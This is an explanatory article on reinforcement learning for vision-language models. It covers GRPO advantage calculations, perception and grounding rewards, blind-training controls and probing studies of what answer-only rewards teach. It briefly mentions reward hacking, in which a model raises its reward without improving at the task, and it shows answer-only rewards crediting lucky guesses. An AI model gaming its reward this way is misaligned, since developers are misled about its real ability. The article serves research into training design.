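# Perception and Grounding Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Models

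## How answer rewards train a vision-language model, and where a perception signal can enter

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images or video as input. People use VLMs to read charts, solve geometry problems from diagrams or find buttons on screenshots, and the models often write out their reasoning before answering. Developers often finish training a VLM with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several responses to a question, a program scores them, and an update makes the better ones more likely. In answer-only training, the score depends on the final answer and usually its format, but not on the model's reasoning or what it perceived in the image. A correct answer can therefore receive full reward even if the model misread the image or didn't use it.

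A perception signal is any addition to answer-only training meant to make the model perceive images correctly or use what it perceives. These signals differ in what they measure and where they enter the training calculation, which this section explains step by step.

### From image to text

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. A VLM has to convert a picture into the same form. The Alibaba VLMs described in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) have three parts: a vision encoder, a small connecting network called a merger, and a language model.

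Gemma 3, a Google model, turns each image into 256 visual tokens, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. The image measures 896 by 896 pixels. The encoder divides it into a 64-by-64 grid of squares, each 14 pixels on a side, and produces one vector per square, or 4,096 in all. Averaging neighbouring vectors reduces the grid to 16 by 16, and a linear projection maps each of the remaining 256 vectors to the width the language model expects. Each resulting visual token covers an area of 56 by 56 pixels, so a small label on a busy diagram may have to share a token with its surroundings. Qwen's merger instead uses a small trained network to turn each 2-by-2 block of features into one token, and the total varies with the size of the image. In one setup, *CoVeR* (2026) reports 300 tokens per image for Qwen3-VL-8B and 391 for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

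After that, Qwen2.5-VL gives the image no special treatment. The visual tokens join the words of the question in the model's context, and the model can draw on both as it writes (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). For each token it writes, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the text so far, then picks one and appends it. Nothing forces the model to base a sentence such as "these two sides are equal" on the visual tokens rather than on the question's wording or on patterns common in geometry textbooks, and the sentence reads the same either way.

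### From answers to advantages

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores each response with a rule or checker instead of a human. *Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common recipe for VLMs as a weighted sum of two rewards. The model receives a format reward for putting its reasoning and answer inside the prescribed tags, and an accuracy reward when its answer matches the reference. Fixed rules are appealing partly because learned scorers are prone to reward hacking, where the model raises its reward without getting better at the task the reward is meant to measure.

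*Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometry question that shows what the rule misses. In a circle with centre O, AC is parallel to OB and angle BOC is 50°, and the task is to find angle OAB. The diagram shows that OA and OB are radii, which the wording does not state. Triangle AOB is therefore isosceles, and further angle calculations give 25°.

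Suppose the model samples five responses, or rollouts, to this question. In rollout 1, it reads the radii off the diagram and works out 25°. In rollout 2, it ignores the diagram and halves the given 50° angle, which is a reasonable guess in circle exercises, and also gets 25°. In rollout 3, it reads the diagram correctly but makes an arithmetic error and answers 30°. In rollouts 4 and 5, it misreads the diagram and gets other wrong answers. The checker returns 1 for the first two rollouts and 0 for the other three.

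Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call the workhorse of this kind of training, turns those marks into advantages. An advantage expresses how much better a rollout scored than the others for the same question, and it sets the direction and size of the update:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

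Here $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. In the example $\mu$ is 0.4 and $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6}$, about 0.49. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.4)/0.49, or about +1.22, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.4)/0.49, or about −0.82. (Software that computes the standard deviation with four in the denominator instead of five would give +1.10 and −0.73.)

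The rollout that read the diagram and the one that guessed both get +1.22. Rollout 3, which described the diagram correctly, gets −0.82, the same as the two that misread it. Xiao and colleagues give a similar real case, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B reasons about a right triangle that is not in the figure and still reaches the correct answer. The formula does not account for perception, but experiments are needed to show how much this matters in practice.

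GRPO came from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a text-only mathematics model. The older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of comparable size to estimate how well a response is going. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. An advantage therefore measures only a response's value relative to the others in its group, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. If all five rollouts are right, or all five wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes no learning signal. Bay and Yearick give the probability of this as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that a single rollout is right and $G$ is the group size. For a question the model gets right nine times in ten, all five rollouts get the same reward about 59% of the time. When all five answer 25°, answer-only training gets no signal from the question, even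 if some of the rollouts guessed.

### From advantages to an update

The training step then adjusts the model to maximise an objective. With an image among the inputs, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, build it from one term per token, in essentially this form:

$$J_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$$

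$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid I,q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_{i,t}\mid I,q,o_{i,<t})}$$

The objective averages $J_{i,t}$ over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts in the group, and finally over the training questions. Here $I$ is the image, $q$ is the question, $o_i$ is the $i$-th rollout, $o_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token, and $o_{i,<t}$ contains the tokens before it. The model's adjustable weights are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities the model assigns with those weights. The version of the model that sampled the rollouts is $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$, so the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ measures how much more or less probable the token has become since sampling.

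Multiplying that ratio by the advantage makes tokens from good rollouts more probable and tokens from bad ones less probable. The clip limits how far a single round pushes these probabilities. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a common default, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20% if its advantage is negative.

The last part of the formula holds the model near $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen reference copy, with a strength $\beta$ that *DeepSeekMath* sets at 0.04. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

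$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P\,\|\,Q]=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose one distribution gives "25" a probability of 0.8 and all other answers together 0.2, while a second gives each 0.5. The divergence of the first from the second is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.22, so the order matters. The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal, and it has no upper limit. If the second distribution gave "25" only 0.001, the divergence of the first from the second would be about 5.0.

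The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ is the same for every token in a rollout. The word "radii", the number 25 and the "therefore" between them all get +1.22, and so does every token of the guess. Each token of the guess may even get more weight, because the objective divides each rollout's sum by its length. If the guess has 40 tokens and the careful solution has 200, each token of the guess counts five times as much.

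*DAPO* (2025) introduced a widely used variant, again for text-only mathematics. It drops the KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. It raises the upper clip from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower one unchanged, because the symmetric clip restricts rare tokens most. Under that clip, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in a round, while the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which no probability can reach. DAPO discards groups whose responses all earn the same reward and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with mixed rewards. It averages over all tokens in the group, so tokens in a short guess no longer get more weight than tokens in a longer response. It also penalises responses that run too long.

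Papers use the names GRPO and DAPO loosely. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) presents DAPO for vision-language reasoning with the first three changes but keeps the averaging within each response. Wang, Guo and colleagues use the looser upper clip in their GRPO runs, and Huang and colleagues write GRPO with no KL term. Two papers that report a "GRPO baseline" may therefore have run different algorithms. None of these variations addresses the difficulty in the geometry example. As Huang and colleagues point out, DAPO still applies the same signal to all the tokens of a response.

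### What a perception signal measures

Some signals reward accurate statements. In Perception-R1, by Xiao and colleagues, a judge model, which is a separate model that scores responses, checks how many facts from a prepared list about the image appear in the response. Other signals come from test questions. In PEARL, from *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), the model answers short factual questions about the image separately from the main problem, and the answers are checked by rule. A third type of signal rewards the model for pointing to the right part of the image. In TreeVGR, from *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the response has to include boxes that match labelled ones.

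The usual measure of how well two boxes match is intersection over union (IoU), the area where they overlap divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 to 1. If a 10-by-10 box is shifted sideways by half its width, it still covers half of the original, but the IoU is only 0.33, because the overlap is 50 units of area and the two boxes together cover 150.

A training signal can measure how much a response depends on the image without needing labels for the image. PAPO, from Wang, Guo and colleagues, favours responses whose probability changes when a mask hides much of the image. VPPO, from Huang and colleagues, makes a similar comparison at each token and gives credit only to the tokens that depend most on the image. However, a response can depend on the image and still misread it. Rollout 4 misread the diagram, yet hiding the diagram might change its answer completely.

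### Where the signal enters

Whatever it measures, a perception signal can enter the reward before GRPO computes advantages, multiply the advantage afterwards, or form its own term in the loss. The table applies the first two methods to the five rollouts, using invented values. The first method adds a bonus of 0.5 to the reward for reading the diagram correctly. The second multiplies the advantage by 1.1 for a correct reading and by 0.9 otherwise.

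| Rollout | Answer reward | Advantage | Advantage with bonus added to reward | Advantage multiplied by factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: reads diagram, right | 1 | +1.22 | +1.54 | +1.35 |
| 2: guesses, right | 1 | +1.22 | +0.69 | +1.10 |
| 3: reads diagram, slips | 0 | −0.82 | −0.17 | −0.90 |
| 4: misreads, wrong | 0 | −0.82 | −1.03 | −0.73 |
| 5: misreads, wrong | 0 | −0.82 | −1.03 | −0.73 |

Perception-R1 (Xiao et al.) and TreeVGR both add a perception term to the reward. Perception-R1 gives the term its own weight beside format and accuracy, while TreeVGR sums accuracy, format and an IoU-based score. In the table, the added term separates the rollout that read the diagram from the one that guessed, and it removes most of the penalty on rollout 3, which read the diagram accurately but answered wrong. It can also restore a training signal when every answer in a group is right, since the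 rewards differ again if some rollouts read the diagram and others did not. The size of the bonus needs care. If it exceeds 1, rollout 3 outranks rollout 2, which guessed the right answer. GRPO's division by $\sigma$ also rescales the bonus along with the rest of the reward.

Multiplying an advantage by a positive factor cannot change its sign, so a right answer stays rewarded, a wrong one stays punished, and an advantage of zero stays zero. But a factor above 1 also enlarges a punishment. Rollout 3 therefore ends up worse off than the two rollouts that misread the diagram, which works against the goal of encouraging the model to read diagrams. VPPO has this problem because it scales each rollout's advantage by a factor that grows with the rollout's average dependence on the image, whatever the sign of the advantage. It also multiplies each token's term by 1 or 0, which confines credit to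 the most image-dependent tokens. PEARL avoids the problem because it multiplies every advantage for a question by the same number, the model's average score on that question's perception test, capped at 0.5. That factor changes how much the whole question counts, but it is the same for rollouts 1 and 2.

A term in the loss leaves the advantages alone. (The loss is the objective with its sign flipped, so adding a term to one subtracts it from the other.) PAPO adds this to each token's term in the objective:

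$$+\,\gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(o\mid q,I)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(o\mid q,I_{\mathrm{mask}})\big]$$

$I_{\mathrm{mask}}$ is the image with many of its patches hidden, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of PAPO's term. The formula now contains two KL divergences. The penalty keeps the model close to the reference model, while PAPO's term increases the divergence between the model's probabilities with the full image and with the masked one. PAPO's term applies to every rollout, whether its answer is right or wrong. Under plain GRPO, it still provides a training signal when all rollouts in a group get the same answer reward, in which case the answer reward provides none.

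A method can use more than one route. In PEARL, Zhang and colleagues scale the advantages on the main problem and also compute separate advantages for the answers to the test questions, which they use in a second GRPO objective weighted at 0.1.

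## Testing whether answer rewards already teach a model to use the image

Answer-only training gives a lucky guess the same reward as a correct answer based on the image. It may still improve perception, because a model that reads the image correctly gets more answers right. A developer should find out how much answer rewards alone improve perception before adding a perception reward.

### Reading the errors

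The simplest check is to take questions the trained model got wrong and work out why. Wang and colleagues did this by hand before designing PAPO. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on ViRL39K, a collection of visual reasoning questions, and sorted 200 wrong responses from four benchmarks into four types. In a perception error, the model misinterprets the image, for example by attaching the label x to the wrong side of a figure. In a reasoning error, it applies a wrong rule or theorem. In a calculation error, it gets the arithmetic wrong, and in an inconsistency error, its final answer contradicts its working. Perception errors made up 67% of the errors.

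Xiao and colleagues found similar shares of perception errors in smaller samples. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with answer and format rewards on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. For each model, they examined wrong responses from two visual mathematics benchmarks: 50 from the geometry part of MathVista and 25 from the parts of MathVerse that rely most on the diagram. They counted a perception error when a response misdescribed part of the image needed for the right answer. Qwen2-VL made perception errors in 72% of the MathVista responses and 68% of the MathVerse responses, and Qwen2.5-VL in 78% and 76%. With only 25 responses, a share of 68% has a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 83%.

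These audits show where trained models fail, but not what the models learned in training, because perception errors can become a larger share of all errors even as perception improves. Suppose a model makes 50 perception errors and 50 reasoning errors before training, and 40 and 20 afterwards. It makes a fifth fewer perception errors, but their share of all errors rises from 50% to 67%.

The remedy is to count errors on the same questions before and after training. Zhang and colleagues did this for PEARL with a Qwen2.5-VL model on WeMath, a visual mathematics benchmark. After GRPO, reasoning errors fell substantially but perception errors barely changed. This is better evidence that answer rewards do little to improve perception, though it comes from one benchmark and depends on how the annotators classified responses with both kinds of error.

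An audit of wrong answers also misses right answers that rest on a misread image. Xiao and colleagues judged perception and answers separately on 50 MathVista problems, which makes it possible to count them:

| Model | Right answer, image read correctly | Right answer, image misread | Wrong answer, image read correctly | Wrong answer, image misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before | 15 | 4 | 4 | 27 |
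| Qwen2-VL-7B, after | 23 | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before | 19 | 11 | 3 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after | 23 | 15 | 1 | 11 |

Training increased Qwen2.5-VL's right answers by eight, with four more from responses that read the figure correctly and four more from responses that misread it. Afterwards, 15 of its 38 right answers came from misreadings, and answer-only training would reward all 15.

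### How little a test on 50 problems can show

Xiao and colleagues tested whether answer-only training had changed perception, using the same 50 problems and the exact form of McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same items. The test uses only the discordant cases, where one model read the image correctly and the other did not, because problems that both models read correctly or both misread don't show which model is better. If training had no effect, each discordant case would be equally likely to favour either model.

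For Qwen2-VL, one discordant case favoured the original model and five favoured the trained one. The chance of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is 2 × (1 + 6)/64, or 0.22. For Qwen2.5-VL, the split was two to four, which gives 2 × (1 + 6 + 15)/64, or 0.69. Both values are far above the usual 0.05 threshold, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that answer-only training fails to improve perception.

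There are too few cases to support that conclusion. With six discordant cases, only a 6–0 split reaches significance, at 2/64, or 0.03. If training corrected five misreadings for every one it introduced, six discordant cases would split 6–0 only about a third of the time, so the test would miss this large improvement about two times in three. Both models also read more images correctly after training, with Qwen2-VL rising from 19 to 23 and Qwen2.5-VL from 22 to 24.

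A developer using this test needs more problems. With 17 discordant cases, the test would detect a true five-to-one effect about 86% of the time. Getting 17 would take roughly 140 problems if discordant cases occur at the rate Xiao and colleagues saw, six in every 50.

### Training without the images

Blind training, unlike an error audit, doesn't depend on human judgement about why a response failed. A developer repeats the training run with the images removed or replaced by a blank canvas, then tests the model with real images. Any improvement in the blind-trained model can't have come from the training images.

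Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran this control on Geometry3K in *Same Reward, Different Skills*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 100 GRPO steps under each of four conditions: with the real image, a caption written without knowledge of the question, no image, or a plain gray canvas. They used three random seeds per condition and kept the vision encoder frozen. The untrained model scored 0.175 on the 601 test questions with their images and 0.068 without them. The table gives the gains over those scores.

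| Shown during training | Gain, tested with images | Share of the real-image gain | Gain, tested without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | +0.238 | 1 | +0.036 |
| Caption | +0.171 | 0.72 | +0.037 |
| No image | +0.137 | 0.57 | +0.044 |
| Gray canvas | +0.125 | 0.52 | +0.032 |

A model trained on gray canvases improved 52% as much as one trained on real images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B the figure was 78% (confidence interval 64% to 92%), but Ye and colleagues trained only one 7B model per condition.

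Blind training may have only taught the model to present its answer in a form the checker could extract. To test this, Ye and colleagues looked at the 497 questions on which the untrained model already gave an extractable answer. On those questions, the gray-canvas runs still recovered 51% of the real-image gain. Their explanation is that training strengthens any way of answering that earns reward, including ways that don't need the image, and that the model can still use images when it gets them at test time.

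Removing images at test time is a common way to check whether a model depends on them, but only blind training measures whether its improvement came from them. In the last column of the table, the blind-trained models lose most of their improvement when the test images are removed, so they clearly use images. Someone who ran only that test might conclude that the models had learned to see better during training, even though they trained without images.

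### Checking how much a benchmark needs its images

A cheaper check needs no training at all. The developer runs the untrained model on a benchmark with and without the images and compares the scores. The raw ratio of the two is misleading for multiple-choice questions, where guessing earns points in both conditions. Ye and colleagues therefore subtract chance from both scores:

$$\rho_{\text{blind}}=\frac{a_{\text{blind}}-c}{a_{\text{image}}-c}$$

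Here $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with the images. The chance level $c$ is the average of $1/k$ over questions with $k$ options, or zero for questions with free-form answers. The result, chance-corrected blind retention, is the share of above-chance accuracy that survives without the images. These are some of their results for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B:

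| Benchmark | With image | Without | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse, multiple choice | 0.465 | 0.394 | 0.260 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 0.506 | 0.413 | 0.263 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MathVista, multiple choice | 0.725 | 0.512 | 0.332 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| BLINK | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.377 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVista, free-form | 0.504 | 0.115 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
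| MMStar | 0.554 | 0.261 | 0.269 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

BLINK, a test of basic visual skills, and MathVerse have similar raw ratios. After the correction, the model without the image keeps about a quarter of its above-chance accuracy on BLINK and two thirds on MathVerse. A gain on MathVerse is therefore much weaker evidence of better perception than a gain on MMStar, where the blind model does no better than chance. The estimates are rough, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.45 for BLINK, and they depend on the choice of $c$. For example, HallusionBench, which has yes/no questions, scores 0.79 with chance set to zero and −0.26 with chance set to one half.

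The same check works on training data such as ViRL39K, which Wang and colleagues and the PEARL team both used. Without the images, Gemma-3 kept 73% of its accuracy on the dataset's free-form questions, and InternVL3-9B kept 48%. A model that ignores the images can therefore still earn much of the reward.

### What improved and what got worse

Benchmark scores also combine different visual skills. Ye and colleagues separated them using plots of labelled points and questions that give more or less information about where to look. In a cued readout question, the plot marks a point and the model reads its value. In a find-and-bind question, the model gets only the point's name and has to locate it before reading its value. In a discovery question, it gets only a description, such as "the point with the smallest y-coordinate", and has to work out which point fits.

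To rule out guessing, they tested the first two skills with pairs of images that differ in one fact, so the same question has a different answer for each image. A pair counts only if the model gets both right, so a model that ignores the image and gives the same answer twice scores zero.

Training on Geometry3K with real images improved the 3B model's cued readout score by 0.143, but training with gray canvases improved it almost as much, by 0.138. The model's score for locating a named point barely changed, at +0.018 with real images and −0.028 with gray canvases. Answer rewards did teach the 7B model a little about finding things in images. Training with real images raised its score for locating named points by 0.035 (interval 0.013 to 0.058), while the gain of 0.012 with gray canvases was indistinguishable from zero.

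Longer training could harm grounding, the ability to connect words to the right part of an image. In two further runs, Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model on real Geometry3K images for 400 steps and also updated the vision encoder. Benchmark accuracy rose from 0.175 to 0.436 in one run and 0.453 in the other. The score for locating named points rose slightly from 0.455 in the untrained model, then fell to 0.407 and 0.413. Ye and colleagues call this loss grounding corrosion. These runs also used a different question filter and reward from the 100-step runs, so the cause could be the length, the encoder, the filter, the reward or some combination.

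Some of the losses have nothing to do with the training images. Each of the three gray-canvas runs lost between 45 and 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved. All three runs failed on the same 40 images, and on 39 of those they gave the same wrong answer. On 29 of those 39, at least one model trained on real images also gave that answer.

### Changing the questions and keeping the reward

Ye and colleagues then asked whether ordinary answer rewards would teach perception if the questions required it. They generated plots with 8 or 12 labelled points and wrote discovery questions about them. In one, the model has to give the x-coordinate of the lowest point, K8, which lies at (−1, −1). In a twin image, K8 lies at (6, −1), so the answer to the same question changes from −1 to 6. In a second kind of question, the model only has to name the point that fits the description. The training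 set had 2,880 prompts.

Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered each prompt 16 times with the image and 16 times without it. Of the 46,080 responses without the image, 133 (0.3%) were correct. On 93% of the prompts, the image raised the success rate and the model got some responses right and others wrong.

They trained the 7B model with standard GRPO, giving half the reward for a correct answer and half for format, with no perception signal. On new plots with 20 points, more than any in training, discovery accuracy rose from 0.425 to 0.740 after 30 steps and 0.875 after 100. Accuracy at locating named points, a task absent from the training questions, rose from 0.620 to 0.950 on the same plots. It also rose from 0.768 to 0.948 on an older set of coordinate plots that Ye and colleagues had built separately. Accuracy on tasks in other visual formats, such as tables, changed by at most 0.053,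 so the skill transferred little beyond coordinate plots.

Several controls bear on where the improvement came from:

- With gray canvases at test time, discovery accuracy dropped to zero.
- With gray canvases during training, the model gained essentially nothing in 30 steps. Across four seeds, real-image training beat it by 0.354.
- With real images plus a caption that often gave away the answer, the model earned nearly full reward in training. Tested on images alone, it gained 0.120, against 0.323 for models trained without captions.

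The gray-canvas training result is limited evidence because that model almost never answered correctly, so it had little to learn from. The caption experiment is stronger evidence because the model received as much reward as the others and saw the same images, yet learned much less about using them.

Training only on the constructed questions made the model worse at ordinary ones. After 30 steps, its accuracy on held-out ViRL39K questions had fallen from 0.509 to 0.419. Training on a mix of one third constructed and two thirds ordinary questions gave a score of 0.519 and kept more than 80% of the discovery gain. Training on ordinary questions alone gave the best ViRL39K score, 0.548, but no discovery gain. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

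Ye and colleagues conclude from this that a task should be learnable and should require the image for a correct answer, a design rule they call visual resolvability. Learnability matters because GRPO learns from answer rewards only when a group contains both right and wrong answers.

Under this rule, a developer should fix the questions before changing the reward. Sampling responses with and without the image identifies questions the model can answer without it. The developer can then rewrite or replace those questions, or add others that require the image. Ye and colleagues used their samples to describe the training data, not to filter it, so the benefit of filtering is a reasonable inference that they did not test. They also worked with synthetic plots, where it is easy to make the image necessary; this may be harder with photographs and real documents. They never compared better questions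 with a perception signal on the same data, so their results don't show that such signals are redundant.

The stopping point also matters. The training reward on the constructed questions passed 0.97 by step 13, but discovery accuracy on the denser development plots kept rising until step 75. A developer who stopped training when the reward levelled off would have missed much of the gain.

### What changes inside the model

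The vision encoder stayed frozen while the 7B model learned to find points, so each image produced the same visual tokens before and after training. The improvement had to come from how the language model used those tokens. Other researchers have looked for the same effect inside trained models.

In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to act in four simulated environments. The model crosses a grid while avoiding holes in FrozenLake, builds an equation from playing cards in EzPoints, pushes a box to a target in Sokoban, and searches a 3D scene for an object in Navigation. The rewards were based on what happened in the environment, with penalties for breaking its rules, and none scored perception. Success in FrozenLake rose from about 16% to 78%.

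The model also improved by up to about 11 percentage points on simple questions about still images from these environments, such as how many holes a map contains. Supervised training on 2,400 expert demonstrations per environment gave no such improvement.

To locate the change, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the answers from the vectors at different stages of the model. A probe succeeds if the vectors contain the information in a form it can pick out. In FrozenLake, probe accuracy at the output of the vision encoder stayed between 66% and 69% throughout training. For vectors from halfway through the language model, it rose from 81% to about 92%. In Sokoban, encoder probe accuracy likewise stayed between 21% and 24%, while middle-layer accuracy rose from 48% to 64%.

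The flat encoder results mean that the information did not become easier for this probe to extract. Zhang, Liao and colleagues note that these results don't rule out other changes in the encoder. The language model receives the image only through the encoder, so anything a probe finds in the middle layers must already have been in the encoder's output. The Sokoban encoder probe, at 21–24%, therefore failed to extract information that was there.

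The untrained model also had information that it didn't use in its answers. It answered 29% of the FrozenLake questions correctly, while a probe on its middle layer got 81%. Training could therefore improve the answers a great deal without improving the encoder.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues suggest that part of the improvement comes from attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. They divided the average attention an image token receives by the average over all tokens. This ratio rose from 0.340 to 0.358 during training, while the ratio for text tokens fell from 2.698 to 2.660. Because these shifts are small, they tested the idea by adding a fixed bias towards image tokens in the later layers of the untrained model. Accuracy rose from 28.9% to 33.9% in FrozenLake and by 1 to 3 points in the other environments. A bias towards text lowered FrozenLake accuracy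 to 23.3%. Attention to the image probably contributes to the gains but explains only part of them.

### Taking models apart by layer

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found the same shift in attention in models trained for visual reasoning. For three families of publicly released models, it compared the base model, the model after a cold start (supervised training on worked examples) and the model after reinforcement learning. In every family, reinforcement learning increased attention from reasoning tokens to image tokens in the middle and later layers.

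Their accuracy measures gave less consistent results. The vision score counts questions the model answers correctly with the real image and wrongly with a black one. The vision-to-reasoning score counts questions it answers correctly both from the image and from a written description of it. From cold start to the end of reinforcement learning, vision-to-reasoning scores rose in all three families, from 55 to 61, 46 to 54 and 56 to 59. Vision scores fell in the first and third families, from 47 to 42 and 40 to 35, and rose in the second, from 44 to 50.

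A model's vision score can fall even if its vision hasn't got worse. If the model reads an image correctly before and after training, but also learns to guess the answer from the text, the question no longer counts toward the score. Evaluations therefore need to report blind accuracy, which is accuracy without the image, alongside the vision score.

To find out which layers carry the gains, Li and colleagues divided each language model into early, middle and late thirds and swapped layers between versions from different training stages. Putting the middle and late layers from the final model into the cold-start model raised vision-to-reasoning scores by 3 to 5 points and text-only reasoning scores by 1 to 4 points in all three model families. Vision scores fell by 5 and 7 points in two families and rose by 2 in the third. The middle and late layers therefore carry some of the gains from reinforcement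 learning, but transferring them does not reliably improve vision.

They went further and argued that training the late layers is necessary. As a test, they repeated reinforcement learning on one model while freezing a third of the layers at a time:

| Model | Vision | Vision-to-reasoning | Text-only reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| After cold start | 34 | 21 | 26 |
| After RL, all layers trained | 33 | 29 | 34 |
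| After RL, early layers frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| After RL, middle layers frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| After RL, late layers frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 |

With the late layers frozen, the model kept six of the eight points gained in vision-to-reasoning and all eight in reasoning. These numbers don't support Li and colleagues' claim that freezing those layers eliminates the improvements. The table supports the weaker claim that the early layers can stay frozen without loss on these three measures.

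### Measuring the room for improvement

A developer also needs to know whether better perception would help on their task. *Perception or Reasoning?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate this, called Perception and Reasoning Attribution (PARA). PARA tries two kinds of help on the questions a model gets wrong.

For perceptual headroom, a stronger model describes the image without seeing the question, and the original model tries again with that description. For reasoning headroom, the original model describes the image and the stronger model answers from the description. This second kind of recovery counts only if the stronger model can also answer from the image itself. If $F$ is the set of original errors, $P$ the errors fixed by better descriptions and $R$ those fixed by stronger reasoning, then

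$$\text{perceptual headroom}=\frac{|P|}{|F|},\qquad \text{reasoning headroom}=\frac{|R|}{|F|},\qquad \text{reasoning index}=\frac{|R|}{|P\cup R|}$$

Suppose a model makes 100 errors. Better descriptions fix 40 of them, and stronger reasoning fixes 30, including 20 that better descriptions also fix. Perceptual headroom is 0.40 and reasoning headroom is 0.30. Together the two fix 50 errors, so the reasoning index is 30/50, or 0.60.

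Yang and colleagues applied this to four VLMs on 17 benchmarks, using 200 questions from each and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Luna as the stronger models. Qwen3-VL-4B had more perceptual than reasoning headroom on PerceptionBench, a test of fine visual detail (0.42 against 0.13), but more reasoning headroom on MMMU, which covers academic subjects (0.57 against 0.46). The balance also varied by model on the general benchmark MME, where Qwen3-VL-4B had more reasoning headroom (0.47 against 0.38) and Gemma-3-27B had more perceptual headroom (0.79 against 0.51). A benchmark's reputation as a test of perception or reasoning therefore doesn't reliably show which of the two a particular model needs to improve.

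Benchmarks with more perceptual headroom tended to show smaller gains from reinforcement learning, while those with a higher reasoning index tended to show larger gains. For example, GRPO raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score from 30.3 to 37.1 on MATH-Vision, but only from 24.8 to 25.7 on PerceptionBench. This fits the view that answer rewards improve reasoning more readily than perception, but the benchmarks also differ in difficulty, answer format and similarity to the training data, any of which could produce the same trend.

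The method is also somewhat biased towards classifying errors as perceptual. An error counts as perceptual if the model succeeds with a description from either stronger model, with or without the original image, so the model gets up to four extra attempts. The test for reasoning errors allows two attempts and adds a condition. Some errors may disappear because the prompt changed, and repeating the test with an irrelevant description would show how many. The samples are also small on easy benchmarks, since a model that is right 92% of the time makes about 16 errors in 200 questions.

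PARA and the hand audits give very different results for MathVista. Xiao and colleagues blamed perception for 78% of the errors that Qwen2.5-VL-7B made on its geometry problems after training. In PARA, better descriptions fixed only 15% of Qwen3-VL-4B's MathVista errors, and the two kinds of help together fixed about 18%. The models and question samples differ, and a description written without the question may omit a length or label that matters. Still, an annotator can find a misreading in a response that would have been wrong even without it. A developer can estimate how much a perception signal could help by correcting the misread fact and checking whether the model then gets the answer right.

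Yang and colleagues found that GRPO reduced perceptual headroom on only two of seven benchmarks. But headroom, like the error shares, is a fraction of the errors that remain after training, so it can rise even as perception improves if training removes mostly reasoning errors.

### Where the findings agree and conflict

The findings are most consistent on what reinforcement learning changes. Zhang, Liao and colleagues found more attention to image tokens after training, as did Li and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues showed that a model can learn to find things in images with its encoder frozen. The findings on the encoder are less consistent, since Li and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues in which reinforcement learning improved the vision encoder more than supervised training did.

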